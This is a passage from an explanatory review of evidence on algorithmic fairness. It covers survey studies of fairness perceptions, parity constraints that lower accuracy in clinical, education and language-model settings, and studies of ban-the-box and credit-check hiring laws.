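The way information is presented also affects what people judge fair. With ten people on the screen, counting how many from each group an algorithm flagged is easier than working out error rates. Srivastava and colleagues tried a version that did the arithmetic for participants. Demographic parity still matched the judgements of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictions* (van Berkel, Goncalves and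 colleagues, 2021), a study of 80 people, found that the type of chart alone significantly changed judgements of fairness.

People also judge an accuracy gap between groups differently when they have a possible explanation for it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, about a system that predicts cancer in two racial groups. Participants rated three possible joint models, in some cases after learning how accurate a separate model for each group would be. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, they preferred a joint model that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models were 95% and 85% accurate, participants gave the highest average rating to a joint model that kept the same gap.

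This result is strange because another option offered 95% accuracy for both groups, which would have helped one group without hurting the other. The evidence that participants preferred the gap to 95% for both is weaker than the evidence that they preferred the gap to 90% for both. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a baseline. Some may also have doubted that a model could reach 95% for both groups. Participants were less inclined to favour the gap when the group with the better results also had more training data, which suggests that they distinguished a harder task from careless data collection.

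People's choices also depend on the stakes. Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose between three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 89% of women and 99% of men. The most equal was right for 86% of each, so choosing it meant levelling down, or accepting lower accuracy for both sexes. More people chose the most accurate algorithm when it predicted skin cancer than when it predicted flu symptoms, and more chose it for jail sentences than for bail amounts.

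Participants who choose between formulas may not know what each one would do. In *I think this is fair* (2025), stakeholders selected from eight named criteria or made up their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, equal opportunity 20 times and equalized odds 10 times. But someone who likes the description of counterfactual fairness may not realize that its strict form can force a college to admit students by lottery. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), researchers instead inferred preferences from participants' reactions to a medical tool's predictions. For race, the inferred weights were 0.44 for error-rate parity, 0.42 for calibration and 0.14 for demographic parity.

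The wording of a survey can determine how people answer it. Lima and colleagues described an algorithm that "treated everyone equally", which few people would object to. They also said it was equally likely to recommend candidates from any group. They meant equal treatment of similar people, but a participant could reasonably take the description to mean demographic parity. Naming the decision-maker also affects answers. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people judged the same assessments less fair when they thought an algorithm had made them.

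### What a majority preference can establish

A survey can test a claim about what people think. The bail study, for example, is evidence against the claim that the public equates fairness with equal accuracy. Institutions can also use surveys to anticipate whether a policy will be unpopular. Researchers sometimes go further and use such findings to justify their choice of fairness measure. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) adopts demographic parity partly because earlier studies found that it matched lay people's views better than the alternatives, but the later surveys make that a weak reason.

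A majority can also be wrong, particularly about how to treat a minority. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of a job-matching system, 89% of participants belonged to clusters whose members cared only about performance measures. The researchers warn that averaging everyone's preferences could drown out those of people who care about fairness. The usual samples make this problem worse. Of the participants Srivastava and colleagues recruited, only 12% were Black, 74% were liberal, and none had anything to lose from the algorithms they judged.

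What people consider fair may not be good for the people it is meant to help. A proportional split of the $50,000 gives $5,000 to an applicant with a 10% repayment rate. If that rate is the applicant's chance of repaying, the lending model in the previous section predicts that the loan would lower their credit score by about 128 points on average. Saxena and colleagues didn't tell participants what happens to borrowers who default, so we can't tell from the survey whether participants would accept that result.

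Forcing people to choose between two models can hide their objections to both. In eight of the twelve versions of the bail survey, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model. Across the survey, 39% of participants rated at least one model as largely unbiased but not very fair. One explained that wrongly denying bail to 35% of both races was still a high error rate. This objection fits the welfare critique because it concerns the number of people harmed, which equalising the rates doesn't address. In nine of the twelve versions, Harrison and colleagues found no significant preference between the two models, and at least 24% of participants favoured each one.

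Surveys are most informative when people's reactions are part of a policy's effects. For example, the case for a race-blind medical model depends partly on how many patients would distrust one that used race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied a similar question in 2018, but about predicting crime. Harrison and colleagues give the share of participants in that study who approved of using race as 17% in one part of their paper and 21% in another, rising to 42% if race made the predictions more accurate. Surveying patients in a similar way, and telling them how much race actually improves accuracy, would help a clinic decide whether to include race in its diabetes model.

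## Tests of bias-correction methods on trained models

Bias-correction methods make a model satisfy a chosen fairness criterion by changing the training data, the training objective or the trained model's outputs. Researchers usually test these methods on old records or sets of questions, so they measure how the outputs change but not how people are affected afterwards. A correction that makes a model miss more tumours in old scans would probably harm patients. A lower score on a multiple-choice test for chatbots is much weaker evidence of harm, because nobody acted on the answers.

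### How a model can satisfy parity by getting worse

Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide who gets a lung scan, and 100 people in each of two groups will develop cancer. In group A, 50 people have an 80% risk, 50 have a 60% risk and 150 have a 20% risk. In group B, 50 people have an 80% risk and 300 have a 20% risk. Everyone else has no risk. A model trained for accuracy flags people whose risk is above 50%, so it finds 70 of the cancers in group A and 40 of those in group B.

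The clinic now requires the model to find the same share of cancers in both groups. The table shows two ways to do this.

| | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 40 | 40 | 130 |
| Flag fewer people in A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| Flag more people in B | 70 | 70 | 160 | 220 |

A program that searches for the most accurate model with equal rates will select one that flags fewer people in group A. This is levelling down, because the model misses 30 more cancers in group A and finds no more in group B. The program selects this model because accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. If the clinic counted a missed cancer as three times as bad as a false alarm, flagging more people in group B would be the less harmful way to equalize the rates.

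Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that this problem is common. Most fairness constraints require two rates to match but don't specify how high they should be, and developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about, in both groups, usually closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, but this harms the better-served group as well as helping the worse-served one.

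They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, which uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They let the model be more complex than in the original example, so that it could treat men and women differently, and tried three parity constraints. Each constraint raised the rate for the worse-off sex and lowered it for the other. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which reweights the training data as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, had the same effect. Some of the IBM toolkit's other code samples didn't improve fairness even on the data used to train them.

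These results alone don't establish levelling down in the strict sense, since one group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the other group's loss might have been necessary. They add that developers can easily overlook such losses because fairness reports often give only the gap between groups. In the clinic example, both corrections reduce the gap from 30 points to zero, but one finds 60 more cancers than the other.

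The evidence from computer vision is clearer. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Zietlow and others, who found that most fairness methods for image classifiers improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate of every group. The developers of the methods that Zietlow's team reviewed had not measured error rates on separate test data, which matters because a large image model can make almost no errors on its training data, however many it makes on new images.

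### Minimum rates for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality requirements with what they call minimum rate constraints. A regulator could require the clinic to find at least 60% of cancers in each group, rather than the same share in both. The clinic would then scan 100 more people in group B, find 20 more cancers and cause 80 more false alarms. It would have no reason to find fewer cancers in group A, since that would not help it meet the minimum.

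They tested the idea on the census data, where the uncorrected model gave favourable predictions to far fewer women than men. Ordinary demographic parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A minimum rate raised the women's rate by the same amount and left the men's unchanged, so helping the women had not required lowering the men's rate. A higher minimum brought women up to the men's original rate but reduced accuracy more.

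The census data are convenient for testing, but nobody receives anything when a model predicts that they earn more than $50,000. Mittelstadt and colleagues also plotted the trade-offs on the training data because test data made the curves noisier, so a minimum that holds in their charts might not hold for new people. An institution can meet a minimum without taking anything from the better-served group only if it can increase the number of favourable decisions. A college with a fixed number of places can't admit more women without admitting fewer men, and a clinic needs the staff and scanners to follow up every extra patient it flags.

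In the clinic example, the minimum also conflicts with the threshold rule, because the clinic scans some people in group B with a 20% risk but nobody in group A with the same risk. If a scan is worthwhile at 20%, the clinic should offer one to everybody at that level, which would find every cancer in both groups. Otherwise, the extra scans burden the group they are supposed to help. A minimum is most useful when the clinic can't trust its risk estimates for one group, for instance because that group's medical records are incomplete.

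### Whether equality can justify the loss

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is all that matters in distributing benefits. Suppose a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. A strict egalitarian must prefer that all three drown, because they would then be equally badly off. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that developers who enforce parity often adopt strict egalitarianism by default, without considering whether they believe it.

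Few philosophers believe that levelling down makes a situation better overall. Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that it improves the situation in one respect but makes it worse overall. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off and don't care about the gap itself. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, which is close to the idea behind minimum rates. None of these views gives a clinic a good reason to miss cancers in one group when the other gains nothing.

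A defender of parity can reply that institutions have a duty to treat people equally whether or not it improves outcomes, a view philosophers call deontic egalitarianism. On this view, a clinic may wrong group B by serving it worse than group A, even if the only equal alternative would help nobody. The defender therefore doesn't have to claim that missing 30 more cancers is an improvement in any respect.

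This reply makes parity a coherent demand, but the clinic also has a duty to find cancers, and that duty seems much stronger. The argument is more convincing when unequal treatment is itself an insult. For example, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the state's law on same-sex marriage. The suspension denied licences to opposite-sex couples without granting any to same-sex couples, but many supporters of same-sex marriage regarded it as a step towards equal rights. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same tactic by deliberately weakening a biased product until its owner improves it for everyone. They doubt that many cases of levelling down in machine learning have this purpose.

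### Clinical risk models

Large tests on medical records show how often parity constraints make predictions worse. In an early test, reported in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. They used records from about 199,000 patients at Stanford's hospitals, 8 million people in an insurance database and 26,000 patients in intensive care. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and trait (race and ethnicity, sex or age).

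Each network learned to minimise

prediction error + λ × violation of the fairness criterion

The researchers trained models with penalties for violating demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. They used ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10, with larger values putting more weight on fairness.

The penalties usually reduced the violations they targeted, though in one case a penalty meant to equalise true positive rates between men and women increased the violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. As λ rose, the penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds made predictions steadily worse for every group, with few exceptions. They also generally made the scores less well calibrated.

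The results for demographic parity were more mixed. In the Stanford readmission model, the penalty helped Black patients, for whom the original model performed worst. The researchers measured performance by the probability that the model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who wasn't readmitted. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The original model scored 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. The penalty raised the score for Black patients to 0.69.

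Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah warn that penalties may produce worse trade-offs than strict constraints would. They also stress that a model's performance is not the same as its benefit to patients. If a model ranks patients less accurately, a hospital with limited follow-up care will give some of it to the wrong people, but how much this hurts patients depends on how well the follow-up works.

A second study dropped parity and tried to improve predictions for the worst-served group directly. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, compared ordinary training on all patients with four alternatives:

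- training a separate model for each group
- showing the model equal numbers of patients from each group
- choosing the version of the model that did best for its worst-served group
- changing the training objective to give more weight to groups with worse results.

None of these methods consistently beat ordinary training, though some improved the model that predicts death in hospital. Equal sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.0065 to about 0.003. Training separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. Choosing the version that did best for its worst-served group raised the ranking score for women by 0.007. With so many comparisons, a few of these improvements may be due to chance.

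The result is discouraging for fairness criteria that set minimum rates as well as for those that require parity. A hospital can find more of the sick patients in one group by flagging more people in that group, but that doesn't make the model better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need more data on poorly served groups, or better measurements, to improve predictions for those groups beyond what ordinary training achieves.

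### A student early-warning system

Many institutions can't retrain their models because the companies that sell them don't allow it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what a college can do in this position. Colleges use early-warning systems to predict which new students won't finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. If the predictions seem unfair, the college can often only adjust them after the model has made them.

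The researchers obtained 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they built a similar model from the same data and treated it as unchangeable. They then applied six published corrections and tested the results on 42,138 records they had set aside. They ran each correction separately for age, gender and residency.

The table shows the share of unsuccessful students whom each version failed to flag. These students would never have appeared on an adviser's list.

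| Correction | Women | Men | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| GetFair (adjusts one cut-off for everyone) | 61% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers (adjust scores separately by group) | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option (changes borderline cases) | 50% | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Modification with bias scores (flips selected predictions) | 84% | 73% | 44% | 55% |
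| Bias mitigation (imitates the model to find biased cases) | 56% | 41% | 44% | 77% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction (equalises flag rates) | 12% | 12% | 16% | 9% |

No method gave consistent gains. Modification with bias scores came closest to equal opportunity between men and women. It correctly predicted success for more than 99% of successful students of each sex by predicting success for almost everyone, including most of the students who later failed or dropped out. Reporting only the gap in true positive rates would show an improvement from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, even though the system missed far more struggling students of both sexes. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre".

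When the researchers applied the bias mitigation method to residency, it changed 706 predictions for international students and none for domestic students. The published rates imply that roughly 580 of the 706 students were struggling and lost the flag that would have brought them help. This happened because the method treats the smallest group as disadvantaged and increases its predictions of success, even though the model already predicted success for 92% of international students, compared with 76% of domestic students.

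The reject option method relies on the same assumption, and McConvey and colleagues also count it as a failure because it widened the gap in predicted success. That judgement assumes that a prediction of success is the favourable decision. The method flagged more domestic students, including more of those who were struggling. Struggling domestic students gained if a flag mainly brings help, but the successful ones who were also flagged lost if it mainly brings stigma.

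When the researchers set the reject option method to favour the group with fewer predictions of success instead, the gap between domestic and international students fell from 16 points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%. With the same change, the bias mitigation method had no effect.

Group-balanced conformal prediction found by far the most struggling students because it flagged about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues estimate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. A college that could handle that workload could find more struggling students by changing its cut-off, without any fairness method.

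The corrections were least reliable for very small groups. Only 42 students in the test data were listed as having an unknown gender, which included both non-binary students and those who hadn't answered. The original model correctly identified 67% of the successful students in this group, compared with 97% of successful women. The reject option method raised the 67% to 72%, but the published rates imply that this was one more student out of 18.

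McConvey and colleagues didn't observe how a correction affected any student. They cite limited evidence that the help these systems trigger keeps students enrolled, so a missed flag may harm a student less than the table suggests. The college's real model may also make different mistakes from the replica. But a correction that assumes the smallest group is always disadvantaged would go wrong in the same way at other colleges where that group is already predicted to succeed most often.

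### Language models and minority dialects

Language models produce text as well as decisions, so developers try to correct bias in other ways, such as filtering out abusive language or instructing the model to avoid stereotypes. These measures don't usually enforce one of the formal criteria, but they too are meant to protect particular groups and can backfire.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early language model, produce less toxic text, and all four worked. One trained the model further on harmless comments. The others either steered it away from toxic words as it wrote or had it generate ten replies and kept the least toxic.

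The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. They used harmless tweets in African-American English, equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One steering method doubled perplexity on the tweets in White-Aligned English but more than quadrupled it on the tweets about minority identities. Another affected the two dialects more unevenly as the researchers increased its strength. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the highest strength.

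Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with the original GPT-2's. The corrected models' continuations were worse in both dialects and were especially likely to change the subject. The decline was greater for African-American English.

The cause was label bias. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mark harmless sentences in it as toxic, and much real online abuse mentions minorities. A model that learns from these labels to avoid toxicity also learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities. Strengthening the correction therefore makes the problem worse, while better labels could reduce it.

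This is closer to evidence of harm than a perplexity score, since a person who writes in the dialect would get less relevant replies. But the crowdworkers rated samples rather than using a product, and GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the figures don't show how large the effect is today.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models show covert racism through prejudice against people's dialects. Earlier research had concentrated on overt racism. A developer who checks only what a model writes about racial groups could miss this prejudice, because the text that triggers it need not mention race.

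### Models that ignore real differences

A model trained or told to be fair may also treat groups identically when it shouldn't. In 2024, for instance, Google's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

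They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test for the opposite skill. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question of the first kind asks which item a shop that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law generally requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.

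Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness also takes account of the second half:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made when the groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions where it should distinguish between groups and 1,000 where it should not. It distinguishes between them in 700 of the first set and 300 of the second, scoring 0.7 on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. If an instruction to be unbiased reduces these numbers to 400 and 100, contextual awareness rises to 0.8, but difference awareness falls to 0.4. A test that penalises only wrong distinctions would record a clear improvement because those fell from 300 to 100.

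Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. The two that did best on popular fairness tests, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. When the researchers added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was.

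The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could reasonably seek asylum in the United States. The instructions tended to improve scores on these questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models became more willing to choose one group instead of denying asylum to both.

A lower score doesn't always mean a worse answer. Half of the question sets are about values, such as whether a white American should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. People disagree about these questions, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets that fit their purposes. The instructions affected results on the values questions much more than on the factual ones. The factual errors are harder to excuse and could matter to someone who relies on a model for legal advice, but the study didn't test such uses.

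When Wang and colleagues instead instructed models to notice differences, difference awareness improved but contextual awareness declined, because the models also distinguished between groups when they shouldn't have. The researchers doubt that any single instruction is enough for a model to identify when a difference is relevant.

### Whether reasoning makes decisions fairer

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Some studies have found that this reduces bias, as careful thought sometimes does in people, while others have found that it increases bias. In a 2025 hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, for instance, a reasoning model's interview rates differed by 10 to 12% across race and gender.

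In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. The models predicted income, reoffending and credit card default from written profiles of up to 5,000 real people per dataset. The researchers made two versions of each profile that differed only in the person's sex or race. They counted a counterfactual flip whenever a model gave different answers to the two versions.

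Reasoning increased the share of flips (pairs of profiles that got different answers) in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. Across about 41,000 pairs, it removed 620 flips and created 3,508, raising the share from fewer than 2% of pairs to almost 9%. The models also became much more confident in the new flips, where the average difference in the estimated probability of a "yes" rose from about 2 percentage points to 84.

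Pan and colleagues also tested demographic parity by measuring the difference in the share of "yes" answers between sexes or races. Reasoning, however, increased this difference in four of the nine cases, reduced it in four and left it about the same in one. The difference never changed by more than 3.5 points.

Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose reasoning causes a lender to reject 40 women it would have accepted if they were men, and 40 men it would have accepted if they were women. The approval rates don't change, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity would miss that 80 people were denied a loan because of their sex.

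Some of the flips may have little to do with sex or race. Any small change in wording can change a long chain of reasoning, so a fair comparison would also count the flips caused by changing an irrelevant detail. A decision that depends on an irrelevant detail is still bad for the applicant, but the remedy is different. A lender could run each application several times with such details changed, and send any application that gets conflicting answers to a person.

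## Hiring studies of laws that hide information from employers

People who make decisions also give weight to details that shouldn't matter, and some laws try to prevent this by hiding those details. In the United States, "ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms, where the question often comes with a box to tick. Other laws forbid most employers to look at applicants' credit reports. Both kinds of law apply blinding to human decisions by withholding information that correlates with race, but employers can still see an applicant's race or guess it from a name. Economists can study whether the job-seekers affected by these laws found work.

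*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some kind of ban-the-box law. Most of the laws cover only government jobs, but 15 states have extended them to private employers. Employers can still check criminal records later in the hiring process, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hope that an employer who has met an applicant will find it harder to reject them over an old conviction. Many also expected the laws to help Black men in particular. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans.

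### How hiding records can hurt people without one

Some economists expected employers to respond with statistical discrimination, judging applicants by their group's average. Suppose a warehouse won't hire anyone with a criminal record but will hire anyone else. A new worker is worth v to the firm, and taking an applicant through interviews to the background check costs c. If q is the share of a group with a record, the expected gain from interviewing a member of that group is

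(1 − q)v − c

When the form has the box, the firm interviews only people with clean records. Without the box it knows only q, so it interviews members of a group only if q is below 1 − c/v. The table shows what happens if a worker is worth $1,000 and each group has 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a record | 40 | 20 |
| Interviews with the box | 60 | 80 |
| Interviews without the box, if each costs $700 | 0 | 100 |
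| Interviews without the box, if each costs $500 | 100 | 100 |

At $700, all 60 people in group A with clean records lose their interviews. Only the 20 people in group B with records gain interviews, and they get jobs only if meeting them changes the firm's mind. At $500, everyone gets an interview, as the law's supporters intended. Real employers also see education and experience, so they would be more likely to demand better qualifications from group A than to reject everyone in it.

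An employer can discriminate in this way without disliking anyone, but it is still illegal. Agan and Starr explain that US law bars racial discrimination in hiring even when the generalisation behind it is accurate. In a 1978 pension case, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use women's longer average lifespan to justify setting different terms for them. These rules are hard to enforce in hiring because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason.

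### An experiment with fictitious applicants

To test how employers respond, Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers with entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, some before each place's law took effect in 2015 and some after. They sent the applications in pairs, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and chose at random which applicants had a felony conviction.

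In the 2016 draft of *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), employers that asked about criminal records called back 8.4% of applicants with a conviction and 13.6% of those without one. Race mattered much less to these employers until the laws made them remove the question. In the published version, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards (45% in the draft).

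Many employers had never asked about criminal records, so the laws did not affect their application forms. Agan and Starr subtracted the change in the racial gap at those employers, in case something else had changed hiring in the same months. The laws still widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. The researchers think the best explanation is that employers overestimate how much felony conviction rates differ by race.

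The gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants can widen because white applicants get more callbacks, even if Black applicants as a group don't get fewer. *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) explains that after the laws, the callback rate for Black applicants was between the earlier rates for those with and without records. Black applicants with records therefore got more callbacks than before, and those without records got fewer. White applicants with records gained the most, apparently because employers now assumed that white applicants had no records.

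The net effect on Black men depends on how many of them have records. *Banning the Box* (Shoag and Veuger, 2016) reweighted the callback rates using the share of men arrested by age 23, which is 49% for Black men, and found that the rate for young Black men hardly changed, going from 9.9% to 9.8%. But the fictitious applicants had felony convictions, which are less common than arrests. If fewer Black men have a record to hide, fewer gain from the laws and more lose, so the drop of 0.1 percentage points probably understates the harm.

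The experiment is strong evidence about callbacks because the researchers controlled everything employers saw. But they did not control which employers had the box, and they studied only two places. Invented applicants can't attend interviews, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lost callbacks became lost jobs.

### What happened to employment

Doleac and Hansen looked at employment directly, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, for 2004 to 2014. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, and compared changes in employment in places that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes elsewhere. The laws reduced employment among young Black men without a degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Employment among similar Hispanic men fell by an estimated 2.3 points, but the evidence for this was weaker.

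These estimates combine men with and without criminal records. If the laws had only helped people with records, employment in these groups should have risen. Doleac and Hansen also found that older Black men without degrees became more likely to have jobs, which fits statistical discrimination better than simple hostility, since older men are less likely to have been in prison recently. The harm to Black men was larger when unemployment was high and employers had many applicants to choose from. It was absent in the South, where Black people make up more of the population and employers would find it harder to avoid hiring them.

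This study and the experiment seemed to support each other, and together they made ban the box a standard example of a fairness measure that backfires. But legislators don't adopt laws at random. Comparisons like this one are reliable only if employment would have changed in the same way in both sets of places without the laws, and if the researchers correctly recorded which places had which laws.

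In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Burton and Wasser (2025) found that some of the laws in the original analysis were miscoded. When they corrected the errors, the estimates from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same, but the American Community Survey, with its much larger sample, no longer gave statistically significant evidence of any effect. This doesn't prove there is no effect, but the larger survey should be better at detecting one of this size, and its results now differed significantly from those of the smaller survey.

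Burton and Wasser found no evidence that the survey weights or the kinds of people in each sample explained the disagreement. Doleac and Hansen had already warned that the larger survey changed its employment questions in 2008, which makes earlier and later answers hard to compare. Using only the later years, they found significant harm in that survey too, but they did that analysis before the corrections.

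Kaestner and Wang question the original result for a different reason. They reproduced it for 2004 to 2014, with employment among young Black men falling by 3 to 4 percentage points, but the fall came mainly from laws covering only state government jobs. These laws appeared to reduce young Black men's employment by about 10 points, although only about 2% of the sample worked for a state. The effect also almost disappeared in areas with many state workers, where it should have been strongest.

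The original estimate of a 3.4-point fall is hard to believe unless private employers changed their hiring even where the law didn't cover them, which is possible. State and local governments employed only about 5% of these men, so without a change in private hiring, most of those government jobs would have had to disappear. Kaestner and Wang found no measurable fall in public employment.

Laws covering private employers applied to only 3% of young men without degrees in 2013, but to 26% by 2019. Kaestner and Wang estimate that having any ban-the-box law raised young Black men's employment by 2.5 points between 2014 and 2019, although one might expect more harm in these years if hiding records caused the earlier harm. With a standard error of 2 points, the estimate is compatible with no effect but hard to reconcile with a fall of 3.4 points. The stronger labour market of those years may have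 protected Black applicants, as the earlier pattern with unemployment would suggest. For 2004 to 2019, the estimate is a fall of 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is compatible with both the original finding and no effect.

### Evidence of benefits

Shoag and Veuger found employment gains in neighbourhoods where many people are likely to have criminal records. They ranked neighbourhoods in 91 cities by rates of assault and murder. After a city adopted a ban-the-box law, employment among residents of the most violent quarter of neighbourhoods rose by about 3.5% compared with residents of other neighbourhoods. When they reran the analysis 100 times with the laws assigned to cities at random, the real estimate was larger than 98% of the results.

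They also compared commuters from the same neighbourhood who worked in places with and without a law, which gave a similar estimate of 4.1%. The largest gains were in government jobs, as one would expect if governments comply more often than private firms.

A separate analysis of the American Community Survey suggested that Black men's employment rose by about 3%, while Black women's fell by about 2%. Shoag and Veuger call these results suggestive because they rely on differences between states. Black women are much less likely than Black men to have criminal records, so they have less to gain when employers stop asking about records. Employers also began to ask for slightly more experience and were more likely to require a college degree.

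The result for Black men doesn't directly contradict Doleac and Hansen, because it covers ages 19 to 65 and all levels of education. Shoag and Veuger calculate that Doleac and Hansen's estimates imply a gain of 1 to 2% for Black men overall, with losses among the young and less educated. Both studies could also be wrong. Doleac and Hansen object that the people living in violent neighbourhoods may have changed over time. Kaestner and Wang point out that only a tiny fraction of residents have criminal records even in these neighbourhoods, so a gain of 3.5% seems too large.

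Studies that follow people with known records test more directly whether the laws achieve their main purpose, and most have found little benefit. Kaestner and Wang review three of them. In Seattle, Rose found no meaningful effect on the employment of people who had been in prison or under supervision. In Massachusetts, Jackson and Zhao found that employment among people with records fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, though their employment may already have been on a different path before the law. But in a national sample, Craigie found that the laws raised the share of young adults with convictions who held public jobs by 4 points, or about 60%. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* adds that Craigie found no evidence of statistical discrimination against young, low-skilled minority men.

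Delaying the question about criminal records may achieve little because an employer who would have rejected someone at the start can reject them at the end. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, found that people with records were no more likely to pass a final background check after two such policies took effect. Some employers also break the law by keeping the question on their application forms, as 21% of businesses in Minneapolis–St Paul did in 2016, according to research that Kaestner and Wang cite.

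The evidence that ban-the-box laws harm Black men without criminal records comes mainly from Agan and Starr's experiment, and it is fairly strong for callbacks from private employers like those they tested. The evidence that the laws reduced employment among young Black men as a group is now weak, because it depends on one survey, an early period and laws that covered few of the jobs these men might have held. There is also little evidence that the laws have benefits outside government jobs, so calling them a success would be equally premature.

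### Bans on credit checks

Credit-check bans hide information more completely, because an employer covered by the ban never sees the report. Eleven states had passed one by 2018, most of them around the time of the Great Recession. Legislators wanted to help people who lose their jobs, fall behind on their bills and then can't find work because of bad credit. The bans usually exempt some jobs, such as those in finance.

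Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on employer credit checks reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. Black workers hired under a ban were also 4 points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. These results may seem strange, since the bans were supposed to help Black Americans, who have worse credit on average.

In the warehouse example, the group with more criminal records loses because the firm judges its applicants by the group's average, which is worse. Bartik and Nelson instead emphasise how precise each piece of information is for each group. They estimate that the errors in other screening methods, such as interviews, have a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white applicants.

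Noise matters because a sensible employer gives less weight to an unreliable impression and more to the group average. Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, use a standard formula for this. If s is the standard deviation of ability within a group and n is the standard deviation of the error in an interview score, then

estimated ability = (n² × group average + s² × interview score) / (s² + n²)

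Suppose Black and white applicants both have an average ability of 50, with s equal to 10, and the employer hires anyone whose estimated ability is above 58. A white applicant and a Black applicant both score 70 in an interview, and both have a credit report that also points to an ability of 70. The report has an error of 10 for both.

| | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the interview score | 10 | 16 |
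| Estimate from the interview alone | 60 | 55.6 |
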